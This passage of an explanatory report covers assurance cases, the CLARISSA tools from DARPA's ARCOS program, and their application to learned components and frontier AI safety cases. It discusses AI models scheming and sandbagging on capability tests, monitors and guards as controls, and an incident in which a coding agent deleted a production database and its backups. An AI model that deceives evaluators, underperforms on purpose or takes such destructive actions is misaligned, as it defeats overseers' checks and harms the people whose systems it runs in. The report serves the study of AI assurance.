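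The developers can then refute the defeater, repair the argument or change the system. If the risk is small enough, they can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt. For example, a system that can survive two simultaneous faults might have three. Small risks can accumulate, so CLARISSA counts them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 minor doubts of the same kind might be acceptable, but not 100.

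None of this addresses a doubt that nobody has thought of. The claims and objections in the light example don't cover the electricity supply, so the defenders could refute every objection and a power cut could still leave them without light. This is a serious gap, because under Assurance 2.0 a case is finished only when people are confident that no overlooked doubt could change the decision.

Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. Engineers can find some defeaters by consulting libraries of known vulnerabilities, or by asking a different team to build a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. They can also go through a relevant standard and treat each objective the case does not meet as a defeater. But libraries and standards contain only what someone has already thought of, and a second team may overlook the same problems as the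 first. The method also depends on people wanting to find problems. Discussing the Boeing 737 Max crashes, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their methods cannot work effectively without a genuine safety culture.

### What the tools check

CLARISSA is built around ASCE, Adelard's commercial software for writing assurance cases. ASCE reports structural faults such as a claim with no argument, a missing side-claim or an unresolved defeater. It cannot check whether a step is sound, because the claims are in ordinary English.

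ASCE assumes that every step is sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to a checkbox for approval because objectors have to record their reasons. But it is an odd default for a method meant to counter confirmation bias, because a step nobody has read can look the same as one that several reviewers have approved.

The team also translates cases into logic to check some of their meaning. For each statement, the author identifies an object, a property and an environment. For example, the object might be the ArduCopter software, the property "fit for purpose" and the environment the one it will fly in. ASCE then turns arguments into rules and evidence into facts, and a solver called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim. If it cannot, the user can query the negation of the claim to get an explanation.

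The solver can also look for contradictions, such as software that "has no vulnerabilities" in one part of a case and "has residual security risks" in another. People have to write the rules that define these contradictions, so s(CASP) finds only the kinds that someone anticipated. It also doesn't check whether labels are accurate, so if an engineer labels a set of tests as passed, the solver treats that as a fact.

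Labelling every statement is tedious, so the team added open-source language models to ASCE to do it automatically. In 2024, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* described this support as limited. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a wrong label could still make the solver's answer wrong.

It is also unclear how much of the logic for defeaters the team had built. In October 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues wrote that they had extended the tools to handle defeaters at several levels, including claims that turn out to be false. But in May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that the ASCE implementation did not yet support this kind of reasoning.

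### Two trials

The team's main example was an assurance case for ArduCopter that drew on DesCert's evidence. The top claim was that the software was fit to fly surveillance missions inside a permitted area, and the case had one branch for each of the three Overarching Properties. The team used four theories, including the one for static analysis, and recorded defeaters throughout. Most of the defeaters concerned weak justifications or missing evidence.

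The solver, s(CASP), found at least one gap. The team had written a rule that every assessment of the drone must be complete, and the solver found nothing in the case to show that the security assessment was. A careful reader could have spotted that, but a tool can repeat the check whenever the case changes.

The branch on side effects argued only that there were no known hazards or vulnerabilities, so it did not rule out unknown ones. Varadarajan and colleagues do not report how many defeaters they resolved, or compare reviewers who used the tools with those who did not. The trial therefore shows that engineers can build such a case for a realistic drone, but not that the tools make reviews faster or more accurate.

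The other trial, the HARDENS study, examined a reactor-protection system on behalf of the US nuclear regulator. It did not assess whether the system was acceptable. *Automating Semantic Analysis* mentions positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in aviation and nuclear power, but gives no measurements of time saved or errors found.

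## Learned components and frontier AI

The ARCOS demonstrations all concerned software whose intended behaviour people could write down. The drone's battery rule, for example, had two thresholds, and engineers could trace each one to code and to tests above and below it. A learning-enabled component gets its behaviour from training on data, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular line of code.

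### Why training breaks the chain of evidence

Suppose the drone also had a neural network that classified the ground in camera images as clear or not clear for landing. The network computes its answer from the pixels using thousands or millions of numbers called weights. One requirement might be that it never classifies the ground as clear when a person is in view. Engineers cannot say which weights implement this requirement, because training adjusts them all together. They also cannot list every pattern of pixels that shows a person. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* explains that developers use machine learning because it is very hard to design a correct algorithm for every situation, but that the training data cannot cover every situation either.

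Code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. In ordinary software, a branch that no test has run may contain a fault. The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated arithmetic, and a single image may exercise nearly all of it. If someone retrained the network on mislabelled images, the drone might land on people, but the same tests would still cover the same code.

This undermines what aviation does best, which is verifying that a system meets its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of that verification. They trace the accidents to an earlier step, checking that the requirements deal with all the hazards. In the 737 Max, the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. With a learned component, engineers still have to find the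 right requirements, and they can no longer count on verification to show that the component meets them.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the component. In *Assurance of AI Systems* (2024), they start from the view that critical components must be almost completely understood, which is infeasible for machine learning. They recommend pairing a poorly understood component with a guard, a simpler program that engineers can verify and that blocks unsafe actions. The drone's guard might forbid landing anywhere except on a fenced pad, whatever the network's output. The safety argument would then depend on the fence and the position check. This approach works only where checking an action is easier than choosing it, and a guard that had to recognise people in any field would itself need a neural network.

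Overarching Properties let developers choose their evidence and, unlike DO-178C, do not require them to trace each requirement to code. But developers of learned components must still find evidence that the network does what was intended. Aviation bodies have therefore worked on more specific guidance. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE set out to write a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983. The European regulator, EASA, published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates components that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The distinction matters because a component that keeps learning may change after it is tested, so the test results may no longer apply.

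### DARPA's separate program

DARPA's public description of ARCOS does not mention learned components. CLARISSA's summary of its work, *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)*, uses a conventional example based on Text2Test's tests of written requirements, and the drone monitor and satellite watchdog were also conventional. Some ARCOS team may have tried its tools on a neural network, but the program's main published examples do not include one. This is a little surprising, since Bloomfield and Rushby gave autonomous systems driven by machine learning as one reason for developing Assurance 2.0.

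DARPA addressed learned components in another program, Assured Autonomy. DARPA (2020) described machine-learning technologies as "inherently unpredictable" and said they lack the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) gives the program's goal as "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally assure a system at design time, then monitor and update that assurance as the system and its surroundings change.

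Vanderbilt University worked on both Assured Autonomy and ARCOS. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, proposes a design process that continues into operation, with an assurance argument that becomes "a dynamic, operational concept". For the landing network, the original argument might depend on the camera images resembling the training data. A monitor would check this during flight, and the drone would stop relying on the network if, say, snow had covered the ground. Someone would then have to show that the monitor detects unfamiliar scenes, which may be nearly as hard as showing that the network detects people.

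William Martin led both programs in May 2022, so ideas could easily have passed between them. But DARPA was still looking for a solution after both had begun. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes another program, CLARA, which aims to make machine learning easier to verify by combining it with automated reasoning.

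### Two test cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, adds another difficulty because a single model may do tasks as different as writing code and advising a chemist, whereas the landing network does only one.

Applying Assurance 2.0 to a learned model depends on four premises. First, the developer can state the top claim precisely. Second, the developer can split that claim into parts that together entail it. Third, test results support those parts to a degree that people can estimate. Fourth, reviewers can find the remaining doubts and limit the harm if those doubts prove justified.

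Two published cases test these premises. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model is not capable of seriously helping cyberattackers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to that template. The template is now mainly of historical interest because the strongest models have become good at hacking. Their developers would have to argue instead that safeguards control this ability.

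The other case comes from Google DeepMind, which argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and of its circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument using Assurance 2.0, which took a team of six about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit case but found problems with nearly every part of it.

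### Stating the claim

DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "AI model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it.

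DeepMind could settle all of this by writing a longer claim, but specifying surroundings that nobody knows yet is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model isn't tied to one system in this way. They suggest studying representative uses in detail, and borrowing the nuclear industry's practice of designing for a justified worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami. They concede that listing enough such events for AI may be difficult.

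A developer can also choose a weaker claim. "This model poses no cyber risk" is hard to support. The same evidence might justify more confidence in the claim that "the chance of cyber misuse causing more than $1 billion of harm in a year is below 1%", because it allows for some risk. A decision-maker needs to know both the claim and how much confidence the evidence justifies. Barrett and colleagues compare these to a weather forecast, which might be for sun all day, and the forecaster's record, which might show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time.

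The first premise therefore seems sound for a particular deployment over a limited period, but it does not support a general claim that a model is safe. The time limit matters because developers are working to improve some of the abilities they say their models lack, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful.

### Splitting it into parts

Goemans and colleagues split their top claim in two: the model would not significantly help people carry out known kinds of cyberattack, and it poses no risk of new kinds. Barrett and colleagues, using invented figures, expanded the second part to say that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that such an attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time.

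The evidence for the damage limit is that no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. This entails the limit only if we add the side-claim that attacks using AI will be no worse than earlier ones, which is a lot to assume. The seven-day limit also has defeaters. Some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep a service running might not follow the shutdown procedure.

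The reviewers of DeepMind's case challenged its assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. Two software failures caused major losses without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of a bad software deployment.

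These examples are weak in two ways. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its case was about deliberate scheming. But CrowdStrike shows that one change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and a scheming model might need only one such change. DeepMind had supported its assumption with little more than a short comparison to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has mostly kept from sabotaging their companies.

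So a developer can make the parts entail the whole, if necessary by adding a doubtful side-claim. The requirement is still useful, because it led the reviewers to the sentence the case depended on.

### Weighing the tests

Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence each part of a small argument would need. The part of their example about taking the model offline has seven elements: three items of evidence and four side-claims. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the doubts about all seven can total at most 5%, so each element needs about 99.3% confidence. By the same arithmetic, each element of a 100-element argument would need 99.95%. They also tried less demanding figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three items of evidence. With those figures, multiplying the confidences gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion, and adding up the doubts gave zero confidence.

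DeepMind's argument tolerates more error, because the model is harmless if it lacks either ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. The chance that it has both is only 1% if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if one flaw in the testing could hide both abilities.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is such a flaw. Good's confirmation measure shows how much it can weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability would fail only one time in 100, a failure scores log 100, or 2, which is strong evidence that the ability is missing. If a capable model would fail on purpose nine times in ten, the same failure scores only log (1/0.9), or about 0.05, and is almost worthless as evidence.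 A model needs some situational awareness to realise that sandbagging would help it, so tests for situational awareness may be least reliable on the models that have the most of it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on tasks like those in the tests, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They did not try to put reliable numbers on this evidence, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two team members who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the output valuable.

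Asking a panel of language models might produce better numbers. Barrett and colleagues tried this with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. The process is easier to repeat than one with human experts, and people can inspect the models' reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

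This premise has the least support of the four. Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, give "very low confidence" when nobody understands how the model works. They call for theories that connect what a test measures to how the model will behave in use. Until such theories exist, setting out the evidence clearly in an assurance case will not make it strong.

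### Limiting the harm from remaining doubts

Goemans and colleagues accepted that nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so they proposed monitoring for them after release. Barrett and colleagues found this circular. The monitoring might miss a new attack, and Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from that residual doubt before accepting it, but they can't assess an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggested putting more weight on resilience, so that the case rests on the ability to recover.

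Guards can help here because they limit a model's actions, whatever causes them. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026), a talk by one of CLARISSA's researchers, describes an incident from April 2026 in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups with a single command. Afterwards the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken. Asking the agent to confirm the deletion would have been a poor safeguard, since the system that chose the action would also have approved it. A separate program that refused such commands, or backups the agent couldn't access, would have limited the damage without anyone having to understand the model.

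It is less clear what a guard should measure when the harm is subtle. A nuclear reactor's protection system can measure temperature, pressure and flow, but there is no comparable gauge for bad advice or for a small flaw that a model has slipped into research code. People can review the work, but the DeepMind reviewers warn that a model may produce more than people can read, and that reviewers tend to trust automated output. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that the field concentrates on "safe AI" when it should put the "safe use of AI" first. Their argument is persuasive where people can restrict what the AI does. A company that gives a model broad access to its systems loses much of the benefit of this approach.

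### What AI companies do now

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI expects it to be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

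According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company confines models to isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them while its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. The document also covers how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them.

Outsiders are also getting closer access. The DeepMind reviewers had little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models in a secure environment on the company's premises. This access should let them check details that the DeepMind reviewers had to guess.

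### How much of this comes from ARCOS

ARCOS has had a traceable but narrow influence on this work. Barrett and colleagues used the confidence calculations that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for Assurance 2.0, and noted that CLARISSA's software makes them simpler. Bloomfield and Rushby list the DeepMind review as an application of Assurance 2.0 on the same page as the CLARISSA tools. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they cite ARCOS as showing that more automation is feasible, but admit that some of the tools are immature. However, Bloomfield co-wrote the DeepMind review, and he and Rushby commented on the earlier study, so neither is evidence that outsiders have adopted the method.

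Safety cases were in use before they were applied to AI. Stroud traces the practice to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set safety goals without prescribing how to meet them, and to the Piper Alpha oil-platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. After the disaster, offshore operators had to show that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Adelard's notation of claims, arguments and evidence grew out of that tradition, and Goemans and colleagues used its building blocks in their template. OpenAI compares its safety cases with those in aviation and nuclear power.

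AI companies would probably have taken up safety cases even without ARCOS. The program paid for tools and for much of the detailed work on one demanding way of judging safety cases. Neither the cyber study nor the DeepMind review appears to have used RACK or the tools for generating evidence.
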